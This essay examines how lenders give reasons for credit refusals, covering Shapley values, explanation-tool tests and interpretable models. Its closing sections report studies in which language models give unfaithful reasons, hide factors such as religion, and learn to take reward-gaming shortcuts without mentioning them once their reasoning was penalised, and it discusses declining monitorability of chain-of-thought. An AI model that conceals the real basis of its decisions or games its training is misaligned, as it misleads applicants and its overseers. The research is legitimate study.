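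One way to choose is to ask what the notice is for. If the credit bureau has recorded too many enquiries for this applicant, correcting that entry would get her the loan, but a notice that named only her short history would give her no reason to check the enquiries. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use a similar case to criticise Shapley values in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, a short history and high utilisation add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5, regardless of other factors. Shapley's method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of those.

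This seems to favour removing factors one at a time, but that method also has a serious weakness. Suppose a lender takes off 100 points if an applicant has high card use, many enquiries or both. For someone with both, removing either changes nothing, so the method attributes no points to either, although together they lower the score by 100. Shapley's method would attribute 50 points to each. Shanklin and colleagues accept this and do not propose a replacement rule.

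Sometimes the lender could give the combination as the reason. "High card use together with many recent enquiries" describes the 80-point penalty better than any ranking of the two factors, and the commentary does not appear to forbid it. But to write this, the lender has to know that the two factors interact, which a list of Shapley values does not show.

### The choice of comparison group

The results above also depend on comparing the applicant with a clean record. The commentary's first method would instead compare her with people who just passed. Under the example's formula, the lowest score above 600 is 620, which belongs to people with a short history and one of the other two problems. The applicant also has a short history, so it explains none of the difference between her score and theirs. If half of them have high card use and half have many enquiries, the average Shapley values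 are 50 for card use, 50 for enquiries and zero for history, so history is no longer listed as a reason, although it ranked first under the first method above.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They took refused applicants from their simulated credit records and compared each one with 50 people chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passers whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants.

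Errors in the model mattered much less than the choice of comparison group. Because the records were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true formula for default risk and could also calculate reasons from it. With the same comparison group, the true formula and the fitted model gave the same leading reason for 93% of applicants. So even if a lender's model is accurate and its arithmetic exact, it can change about a third of its leading reasons by choosing different people for the comparison. That share could be higher or lower for real borrowers, since they built strong interactions between variables into the simulation.

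Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her. That is sensible, and it matches the commentary's first method. But the commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. Nair and colleagues used a much stronger borrower as the reference in their illustration, at the 75th percentile on every factor, though their procedure would also work with a reference near the pass mark. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

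### Tests of explanation tools on real credit records

The most thorough public test of these tools is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. They used the credit records of just over 600,000 Americans who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012 to build four models that predict default. The logistic regression and the small neural network had 44 inputs each, while the boosted-tree model and the larger neural network had 652.

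The researchers then picked 3,000 people whose chance of default was above 10% according to the boosted-tree model, and treated them as refused applicants. Five companies that sell explanation tools named the four factors that counted most against each person. The researchers did the same with four versions of free software.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess tested the answers indirectly. First they looked for applicants who closely resembled the refused person on the four named factors. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of those applicants too. Then they improved the four factors in the refused person's record and measured how far the model's predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four factors chosen at random.

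| Average result | SHAP, largest adverse factors | LIME | Random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models with 652 inputs** | | | |
| Lookalikes accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted chance of default | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Applicants approved after the change | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression with 44 inputs** | | | |
| Lookalikes accepted (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
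| Change in predicted chance of default | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Applicants approved after the change | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly identified features that affected the models' decisions. The LIME tools barely beat random selection in the first test, and their average result in the second was slightly worse than doing nothing. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, probably because it relies on a linear approximation and that model is already close to linear.

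The SHAP tools' results also depended heavily on one setting. Two of the tools ranked factors by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant, so they could list a factor in her favor as a reason for refusing her. On the complex models, these two did worse than the SHAP tools that listed only adverse factors. Knowing that a lender uses SHAP is therefore not enough for an examiner to judge its notices.

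These results are encouraging for lenders that want to use complex models, but they do not prove everything Regulation B requires. Blattner and Spiess showed that the factors named by the good tools did better than random factors and than other factors that closely tracked them. Without knowing the true reasons, they could not show that the four named factors were the most important, and under the commentary a lender may not omit any principal reason. They also did not test the last step, in which a lender turns technical inputs into phrases for the notice.

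Even with the best tools, improving the four named factors got few people approved. Each input has a small weight in a model with 652 of them, and many of the 3,000 people were far above the 10% limit. The researchers also asked companies to find a realistic set of changes that would get each person approved within a year. For the boosted-tree model, the most successful tool got 98% of people approved, but with an average of 235 changes each. For the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any one-year change in the data.

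Counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have led to approval, work best for applicants near the cut-off. A bank can truthfully tell such an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had used her card less. For someone far from the cut-off, there may be no short, realistic set of changes to describe, and the bank would have to list the factors that counted most instead.

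### How often the tools disagree

Blattner and Spiess also checked whether different tools identified the same factors for the same person and model. Two of the better SHAP tools had an average of 2.4 out of four factors in common on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. For two LIME tools, the averages were 1.1 on the logistic regression and 0.3 on the complex models.

Some of this disagreement is trivial. One tool might name mortgage payments 30 days late and another mortgage payments 60 days late, but a notice would probably describe both as late payments. The researchers therefore sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as utilisation and severe delinquency. Agreement between the better SHAP tools on complex models rose to about 2.3 out of four. Their conclusion that grouping removes much of the disagreement is somewhat generous, because agreement passed three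 only when they grouped inputs by type of loan, and a category like "credit card" does not show whether the problem was a missed payment or a high balance.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that tools agree better on which factors matter than on their order:

- *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared tools on a set of German loans. Three versions of SHAP chose the same ten most important factors, but LIME shared only six of them. LIME was also the most stable tool, so a tool can give steady answers and still differ from the others.
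- *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which also audited explanations written by language models, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors. The factor that LIME ranked first, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP.
- *XALIGN* (2026) found that tools agreed about the effect of a loan's length and size but not fully about the borrower's age. LIME and one version of SHAP gave the same direction for age, and a second version of SHAP did not fully confirm it.

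The first two findings concern the importance of factors across a whole set of borrowers, so they do not measure how often an individual would get a different notice. They are still relevant because a notice lists only the few factors ranked highest. The age result may matter even more, because a tool that gets the direction of a factor's effect wrong can list one that was in the applicant's favour.

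Reasons also change when the lender replaces its model. In Blattner and Spiess's study, the boosted-tree model and the large neural network predicted default about equally well, but the four factors that the same kind of SHAP tool gave for a person overlapped by only 30% between the two models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) argues that explanations should stay stable when a model changes slightly, so that lenders can give consistent reasons. That is desirable only up to a point, because two models can refuse the same person for different reasons, and a lender has to give the reasons of the model it used. If retraining changes what the model relies on, a notice that stayed the same would be wrong. Disagreement between two tools about one model is more worrying, because at least one of them may be inaccurate.

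### Why testing does not settle it

The usual tests of whether an explanation tool is faithful to a model can contradict each other, so a lender that tests several tools may not be able to tell which is most faithful. The CFPB expected lenders to do something like this testing when it told them, in the footnote to its 2022 circular, to validate the accuracy of post-hoc explanations.

One common test, called sufficiency, keeps only the named factors and checks whether the model still gives a similar result. Another, called comprehensiveness, removes the named factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose that for the applicant who scored 520, one tool names short history as the single main reason and another names high card use. A record with only a short history scores 640, which is closer to 520 than the 680 for a record with only high card use, so short history does better on the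 sufficiency test. Removing short history raises the applicant's score to 580, while removing high card use raises it to 620, so high card use does better on the comprehensiveness test.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that checks how well an explanation predicts changes in the score, can each reverse another's ranking. They conclude that a lender should state which comparisons its test makes and defend them by the purpose of the notice, rather than look for one correct test. This is good advice for an honest lender, and it would give an examiner something specific to dispute. But it leaves the lender a lot of discretion, and a lender that wants to hide a factor can choose or adjust its explanation method so that the notices mislead.

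The discretion has limits. Every method in the example attributes some points to each of the three factors, and none would support a notice citing the applicant's income. So a regulator can reject reasons that by any reasonable test have no basis in the model, even if it cannot always say which of the real factors should come first.

### Models built to be explained

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model whose structure shows what each factor contributes. Rudin argues that lenders and courts should use such models for all high-stakes decisions. She finds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful items, such as payment history and income.

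Explainable boosting is one of the best-known methods of this kind. It builds small decision trees as ordinary boosting does, but each tree may use only one input, or one of a limited number of chosen pairs. The trees for each input add up to a curve, and those for each pair add up to a table. The whole model then has the form:

f(x) = Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here gⱼ is the curve for input j, and gᵢⱼ is the table for inputs i and j. A lender can plot every curve, look up the applicant's position on each and add the figures to get her exact score. The lender doesn't need a separate explanation method that approximates the model.

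Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, kept the neural network but restricted what it can learn. Its NeuroDecision system, launched in 2018, cannot improve a person's score when any input gets worse. An unrestricted network can pick up quirks in the data and might give someone a slightly better score for missing one more payment. Equifax designed the restriction so that the system could produce reason codes, the standard phrases that lenders print on notices. Nair and colleagues also used a neural network with this kind of restriction to demonstrate their method at Wells Fargo.

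The restriction guarantees that fixing a problem named in a notice will never lower the applicant's score. But the order of the reasons can still depend on the method used to find them. The example's formula would satisfy Equifax's rule, because each problem can only lower the score. It also has the form of an explainable boosting model, with three single factors and one pair. Yet the three methods ordered the reasons differently.

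Explainable boosting lets the lender see the interaction, an 80-point penalty for high card use combined with many enquiries, and decide openly how to report it. A lender with a restricted neural network still needs Shapley values or a similar method to divide the score. The methods agree only if the model has no interactions, as in a traditional scorecard, and even then the lender has to choose a comparison group.

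### What the constraints cost in accuracy

In Blattner and Spiess's study, when a borrower who defaulted was compared with one who repaid, the logistic regression, the simplest model, ranked the defaulter as riskier 82.0% of the time, the large neural network 86.0% and the boosted-tree model 87.1%. Some of the roughly five-point gap between the logistic regression and the boosted-tree model may come from the logistic regression having fewer inputs (44, compared with 652) and not from its simpler form.

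The same study contains better evidence on constrained models. The companies submitted six models trained on the same records. One was a boosted-tree model with 192 inputs and the same kind of one-direction restriction that Equifax uses. Another used only 20 inputs, in a proprietary design meant to be easier to interpret. Blattner and Spiess did not reveal which score belonged to which model, but the lowest of the six was 84.4%, so both constrained models scored at least that. They were therefore at most 2.7 points below the best model in the study and at least 2.4 points above the logistic regression.

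Alcarva found a larger gap, of six points, between a logistic regression and a neural network at the southern European lender. This gap probably overstates how much performance a lender must give up for interpretability, since logistic regression is the oldest interpretable method and a lender today could choose explainable boosting or a restricted boosted-tree model instead.

How much accuracy a lender loses by using a constrained model depends on its data. A lender with a few dozen well-understood inputs may lose almost nothing, while one that uses thousands of raw bank transactions could lose more, because it would have to summarise them before a person could read the model. Any lender can measure its own loss by fitting a constrained and an unconstrained model to the same records, and without that comparison it has no evidence that it needs a model it cannot explain.

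## Should a more accurate model be barred because it cannot be explained?

Lenders should probably be barred from refusing consumer credit with a model they cannot explain, even a more accurate one, if explaining means naming factors that demonstrably counted against the applicant. They can usually switch to an interpretable model with little loss of accuracy, and a refused applicant can often use a true reason for the refusal. The case for a bar is much weaker in fraud detection and medical triage.

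### The argument for a strict rule

The CFPB reached its 2022 position by reading Regulation B. Someone defending the same position as good policy could argue:

1. Refused applicants need true reasons, because without them they cannot find and contest mistakes.
2. A lender that does not know why its model refuses people cannot tell whether it refuses them for unlawful reasons.
3. If complexity excused lenders from giving reasons, they would gain by choosing complex models.
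4. So a lender should use a model only if it can give true reasons for the model's refusals.

The claim about mistakes is slightly too strong. In the FCA's experiment, most people could spot a false entry in a plain list of the applicant's data. But a borrower assessed by a model with 652 inputs would need some guide to which entries to check, and the true reasons for the decision would provide one.

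Notices are meant to help people contest unfair decisions, dispute wrong information and improve their credit. Knight (2024) doubts that they can do so for the newest models, whose decisions depend on a vast and changing set of factors, some with no intuitive link to creditworthiness. That could be a reason to rewrite the law, or for lenders to use fewer and more ordinary factors.

The claim about unlawful reasons is also overstated. A lender knows whether it gave the model each applicant's sex, and it can compare refusal rates for men and women without understanding the model. It may have to infer each applicant's group from other data, because Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants about their sex or race. But if the lender finds, for example, that it refuses 30% of women and 20% of men with similar records, it needs to know which inputs produce the gap to correct it,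 or it will have to try one replacement model after another.

A refusal letter offers weak protection against discrimination. An applicant sees only her own result, so she cannot tell whether the lender refuses people like her more often. A lender that uses a proxy for ethnicity can also truthfully give that proxy as its reason. The risk of discrimination is therefore a better argument for making lenders study their models than for making them send refusal letters.

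The point about incentives is hard to answer. If ignorance were an excuse, a lender would owe applicants less explanation the less it knew about its model, and vendors could sell secrecy as a feature. However, this only rules out an unconditional exemption. A regulator could allow complex models but require lenders to test them more. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that guidance on model risk already works somewhat like this. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, so supervisors end up demanding the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

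### Loans that a simpler model would refuse

The most serious cost of a strict rule falls on people who would repay a loan but whom only the more accurate model would approve. How many there are depends on what replaces the black-box model. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and will accept the same default rate from any model, with these invented results:

| Model | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
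| Traditional scorecard | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Modern interpretable model | 6,200 | 3,800 |
| Black-box model | 6,300 | 3,700 |

The strict rule would mean 100 fewer loans, not the 300 a critic might claim, because the lender doesn't have to go back to a scorecard. In return, 3,800 refused people get true reasons. If one in 38 of them used those reasons to get credit they would otherwise have missed, that would make up for the lost loans. There seems to be no good estimate of the real rate. The FCA's experiment measured whether people could spot bad decisions about invented applicants, not whether refused borrowers went on to correct their files or pay down their credit cards.

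The net figure also doesn't show that some applicants would be worse off. The black-box model might approve 700 people whom the interpretable model would refuse, but also refuse, without an explanation, 600 people whom the interpretable model would approve.

The objection to barring black-box models is stronger when applicants have little or no credit history. A lender may need raw bank transactions to assess them, and interpretable models may lose more accuracy on such data. If a lender showed by direct comparison that it could lend to many of these people only with a black-box model, a complete bar would be hard to defend.

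Even then, the lender might be able to keep most of the benefit by running the black-box model only on people whom an interpretable model had already refused, and using it only to approve. Anyone still refused would get the interpretable model's reasons. Under the current commentary, those reasons might be incomplete because the black-box model also scored the applicant and did not approve them, so a regulator would have to expressly permit this arrangement.

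### Are people's reasons any better?

Loan officers can also give untrue reasons. People are good at justifying a decision after making it, and the justification may differ from their real reasons. If regulators accept officers whose reasons nobody can check, it may seem unfair to bar a model because its reasons are sometimes wrong.

Regulation B does not excuse false reasons from people either, as GMAC found after refusing Terry Fischl credit. Regulators also have grounds to ask more of a model than of a loan officer, because they can check the model. A lender can change one item in an applicant's record and rerun the model, but it cannot rerun an officer's original decision with a different file. One faulty model can also mislead far more applicants than one officer.

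The objection is right that the bar should not make things worse. If a lender gave up its model and went back to having officers pick reasons from a menu, its notices to applicants could become less accurate. A regulator should therefore ask what will replace the model before ordering a lender to stop using it.

### Testing results instead of demanding reasons

Another objection comes from medicine, where treatments often work before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, patients are safer with a system that has good evidence of its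 accuracy than with a less accurate one that a doctor can understand.

Some ethicists have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. A diagnostic tool cannot help patients if doctors distrust and ignore it.

In a well-known example, a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The network's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, but patients with asthma could have died if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home.

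Both sides can cite this case. Defenders of black-box models say the hospital should use a system only for the exact task it was tested on. But a test on past patients would have confirmed the low scores, because those patients had also received intensive care. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score might have noticed the problem. If doctors could not see this, the hospital would have needed a trial of the decisions it planned to make.

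Lenders have a similar problem with their own data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its model refuses some type of borrower who would have repaid, the mistake never appears in its default figures. To find such mistakes, the lender could approve a random sample of the people its model would refuse, but it would have to accept more defaults.

Test results also provide little information about any one person's case. A lender whose model is accurate on average can still refuse a woman credit because the credit bureau has put someone else's missed payment in her file. Good testing would have found most of the faults in Rite Aid's face-matching system, but this applicant needs to know that the missed payment counted against her so that she can get her file corrected.

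### How much does a list of reasons tell anyone?

Even true reasons can be nearly useless. One scoring system in use around 1980 awarded points for time at the applicant's current address:

| Time at address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |

Applicants could not get back to 39 points until they had lived there for seven and a half years. Someone refused after a year would have read "length of residence" on his notice and probably concluded that he should not move, but six months later he would have scored three points less.

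Choosing the reasons can be arbitrary as well. If an applicant misses the cut-off by one point, a small improvement in any factor would have got her the loan, so any of them could arguably be called a principal reason.

A list of factors also leaves out why the lender adopted its rule. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* explains that principal reasons and counterfactuals both point to specific features of an applicant's case. From them, an applicant can learn that where she shopped counted against her, and perhaps how to shop differently, but not whether it is fair to judge borrowers by where they shop. To argue about that, she or a regulator would need to know the lender's reasons for using the data.

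These are good objections to the notices lenders now send, but they don't support letting a lender give no reasons, or false ones. The residence rule would have been less misleading if the lender had said whether the factor raised or lowered the score, or had used a model in which staying longer never lowered it.

Scholars disagree more about explanations that only approximate the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call them "fool's gold" and think they have very little value for lawmakers who want transparency. They would rather openly confront the loss of accuracy that sometimes comes with interpretable models. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* counters that even an approximation can improve users' working understanding of a system and the combined accuracy of doctors and AI.

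That defence is more convincing when the explanation is for a doctor than when it is for a borrower. A doctor can compare the explanation with her own examination of the patient, and she sees enough cases to learn when it is misleading. A borrower gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, and the FCA's experiment suggests that more detail may make her more confident without improving her judgement.

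Some people value an explanation for its own sake, as a sign of the firm's respect, and they accept bad news more readily when the process seems fair. But a polite false explanation could have the same effect, so these benefits support a duty to explain only if someone also checks that the explanations are true.

### Exemptions with conditions

Between a bar and a free exemption, a regulator could allow some models that fall short and attach conditions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for themselves and not for the Bank for International Settlements, consider this in *Managing explanations*. As a first step, a supervisor could require a bank to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs under a variety of conditions. Only then do they consider "explainability waivers", which would be open to a model if:

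- its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models
- it falls short of the explanation standard only to a limited extent
- the supervisor has considered how risky its use is
- the bank adds sufficient safeguards

The safeguards could include frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, some of them run by outsiders, as well as closer monitoring, human oversight and better control of data. A bank might also install a "circuit breaker" that automatically stops the model in extreme conditions. For uses that could seriously harm consumers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appeared.

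Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a complete prohibition could keep banks and insurers from managing risk well and serving customers better. That is a reasonable worry for models that a bank uses internally. Their proposal fits credit refusals less well, because none of the safeguards gives the applicant a reason. A model could pass a stability test, for instance, and still wrongly refuse the same person every time. Credit refusals should be among the last candidates for a waiver, because supervisors, as they note, usually set higher standards for decisions that firms must explain to customers. In the United States, a waiver under model-risk guidance would not exempt a lender from ECOA.

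The conditions are also hard to apply. To decide that a model falls only a little short, a supervisor has to measure how faithful its explanations are, and the paper acknowledges that no universally accepted measure exists. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have also questioned how much human oversight achieves as a safeguard and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

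The proposal is more convincing for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A supervisor could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or set a stricter minimum for the result, so that an error could not reduce the required capital too far. A refused borrower has no comparable protection against a lending model's mistakes.

Other authorities differ on how strict to be. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has one of the toughest rules. A bank there must not treat an outside supplier's model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. The international association of insurance supervisors is more flexible. It suggests that insurers consider a simpler model when the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak, or use the complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. But it accepts that some complex systems will never be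 explainable enough, for which it recommends guardrails and human oversight.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has also taken a flexible approach. Its guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS expects clear accountability and control of AI risks, including those from third parties, but lets firms tailor their approach to their own risks. The requirements on oversight and risk systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

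The draft already had this emphasis on proportion. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* notes that the draft asked institutions to apply the guidelines according to the size and nature of their activities. Under separate MAS principles, firms should give customers a way to ask about decisions made with AI, appeal against them and request a review. A review helps a customer who can show that her data was wrong, but it is of limited use if the reviewer cannot tell what the model relied on.

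### Credit, fraud and medicine

A strict rule suits credit partly because the applicant often knows things that the lender doesn't, such as that a debt belongs to someone else. She also has time to act on the true reason for a refusal, and she can do so without defeating the model's purpose. If she learns that high card balances count against her and pays them down, she is probably a safer borrower. A lender also cannot easily identify wrongful refusals from its own results, so applicants' complaints are a better way to find them.

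Sound methods can rank the same factors differently, even on a scorecard, so a regulator that required a single correct ranking could bar nearly every model. It would be more sensible to bar a model if the lender cannot show that the factors on its notices affected the decision. The lender could show this by changing the applicant's record and rerunning the model, or by an equally direct test.

Fraud detection differs because explaining an alert can help a thief. If a bank tells him that three transfers within an hour triggered it, he will space out the next three. The bank can also investigate an alert and often find out whether it was right, so it can measure the system's errors much better than a lender can measure wrongful refusals. A black-box model is therefore acceptable for raising an alert or briefly delaying a payment, but it is a poor basis for closing an account or freezing someone's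 wages for weeks. Before doing either, the bank should have an employee investigate by a deadline and hear the customer's side. The decision would then be based on the investigation's findings, which the employee can understand even if nobody knows why the model raised the alert.

In an emergency department, a patient has no time to contest her place in the queue, and more patients may die if the system is less accurate. Hospitals can usually see what happened to their patients, and they can run a trial before relying on the system. So in triage, strong evidence that a system is accurate at this exact task should count for more than the ability to explain each score. How much the hospital leaves to the system still matters. Blackman reviews both sides of the medical debate and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system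 that lacks an explanation. A triage nurse who sees an asthmatic patient struggling to breathe can overrule a low score without knowing how the system produced it.

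## Could these rules push frontier developers toward interpretability?

The duty to give reasons will probably push frontier developers only slightly toward interpretability research. Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and interpretability research examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. The duty falls on lenders, who can usually meet it without using a frontier model. Developers already do interpretability research to make their models safer. Some changes to the rules could make the push stronger.

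### From a refusal letter to a research budget

For the rules to have this effect, four things have to happen:

1. The law makes a lender give accurate reasons for its refusals.
2. The lender wants to use a frontier model in its credit decisions, and asks the developer for a way to find the reasons.
3. The lender's business is worth enough for the developer to fund research on the problem.
4. The research also helps to make frontier models safer.

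US law already requires lenders to give reasons for denying credit, and EU law imposes a similar duty. Equifax set a small precedent for how suppliers might respond when it restricted its neural network so that lenders could get reason codes from it. But Equifax's business is credit data, and it did not have to work out what goes on inside an unrestricted network.

The best evidence that a frontier developer sees commercial value in explanations is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei wrote that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to using AI in some applications, such as mortgage assessments. He added that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, particularly in industries that especially value explanations of decisions, and that competitors who did not want Anthropic to gain this advantage should invest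 more in interpretability too.

Amodei gave no estimate of how much such customers would pay. "Legal blocker" also slightly overstates US law, because a lender may use a language model if the lender can find accurate reasons for its decisions by any method.

He also said firms are cautious because developers cannot fully limit what their models do, and a few mistakes in finance could be very harmful. The consultancy Deloitte likewise warns that firms will struggle to validate output from models they did not build and cannot fully examine. Banks would have these worries even if Congress repealed ECOA, so some of the demand for interpretability would exist without any rule requiring lenders to give reasons for their decisions.

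### Do lenders need a frontier model?

Most lenders have little use for a language model when deciding ordinary loans. An applicant's credit record is a table of numbers, which scorecards and boosted trees handle well and cheaply.

In the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey, three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, but foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) accounted for only 17% of reported uses. Firms left the decision entirely to the AI in 2% of uses. The survey is two years old and covered uses ranging from fraud detection to drafting documents, so it is weak evidence about credit decisions today. Lenders may well have adopted AI faster since then.

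A language model is more useful when a credit application includes text. It could read the descriptions on a bank statement, a letter about a gap in employment or a small firm's business plan. This might help applicants with little credit history, about whom ordinary models have the least data.

A lender can use a language model to read documents and leave the decision to a scorecard. Suppose the model reads a car-loan applicant's bank statements and records that her income was irregular and that she was overdrawn four times in six months. The scorecard then combines those two items with the rest of her record to produce a score. The lender can take its reasons from the scorecard without knowing how the language model reads the statements. If the model misread a statement, the applicant has a good chance of catching the error, provided the lender's notice mentions overdrafts and she knows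 she had none.

The revenue from credit applications may also be small for a developer. If lenders put 200 million applications a year through language models and paid 10 cents for each (both figures are invented), developers would share $20 million before paying for computing. The business would be worth more if a bank refused to sign a much larger contract until it could also use the model for credit, or if the same interpretability tools worked for hiring, insurance and public benefits, where EU law also gives people rights to an explanation. The GDPR is therefore a better source of demand than ECOA because it covers more uses, although ECOA's rule on accuracy is stricter in some respects.

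### Could a language model give its own reasons?

If a lender could comply by asking the model why it refused someone a loan, the lender would not need to pay for interpretability research. Language models readily produce such answers. Many also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, called a chain of thought.

However, Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the commentary to Regulation B that a lender's reasons for denying credit must be faithful to the model that made the decision, so a plausible account is not enough. Several experiments show that language models often give accounts that are plausible but wrong.

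Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether the written reasoning of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was faithful by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

An experiment on loans is closer to the lender's problem. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, and also tested them on hiring and university admissions. The method works like this:

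- A separate language model looks at a few applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions.
- For each factor, it writes two versions of an application, one that adds or emphasises the factor and one that removes it.
- The researchers compare the decisions on the two versions across many applications.
- They flag a factor if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the written reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

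Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application described them as belonging to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model refused one, calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

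A lender that copied this reasoning into a notice would tell the rejected applicant that her debts were too high, and she might spend a year paying them down. The notice would also conceal religious discrimination, which ECOA forbids.

The effect is modest (about 90 decisions in 2,500), and the applications were artificial. The models also disclosed a good deal, and when one didn't mention a factor, the others usually cited it in their reasoning. But a lender cannot tell from the text alone whether a model has left out a factor that affected its decision.

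Another way to test a stated reason is to remove the problem it names. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models quiz questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. The models picked an answer and named something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

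When the fact was actually missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model again. In one of three versions of the experiment, this changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant in the other two. So the stated reason sometimes mattered to the choice, but Rastogi could not show this reliably. The results may not carry over to larger models or to decisions about people.

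### Language models as writers of notices

A lender could instead keep its boosted-tree model and use a language model only to explain the results. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) found that language models could put an explanation into words when given a ranking of the factors. The rankings they worked out themselves, however, were generally a poor match for those drawn from the credit model.

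This division of work is sensible, but it uses the language model only as a writing tool. The notice is only as accurate as the Shapley values or other figures behind it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that fluent text with no basis in those figures can persuade people more than the correct explanation. Bank staff who check notices only by reading them would therefore be likely to approve unfounded ones.

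### What happens when training shapes the explanation

A lender might train a language model to give better explanations, for example by penalising reasons that the lender's lawyers dislike. An accident at Google suggests that this training could make the explanations less truthful.

Google's researchers give models automatically graded tasks, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning by mistake. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. These figures come from the report accompanying *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

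Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, yet signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google did not use the affected run in any released model.

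The same thing could happen with loan refusals. If a lender penalised a model whenever it gave the applicant's neighbourhood as a reason, the neighbourhood might disappear from the notices while still affecting the decisions. The lender might sincerely believe it was teaching the model not to use neighbourhoods.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two indirect signs of this at OpenAI: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what the reasoning contains. They found that better pretraining and some design changes raise the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can raise the second. They call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent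 models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

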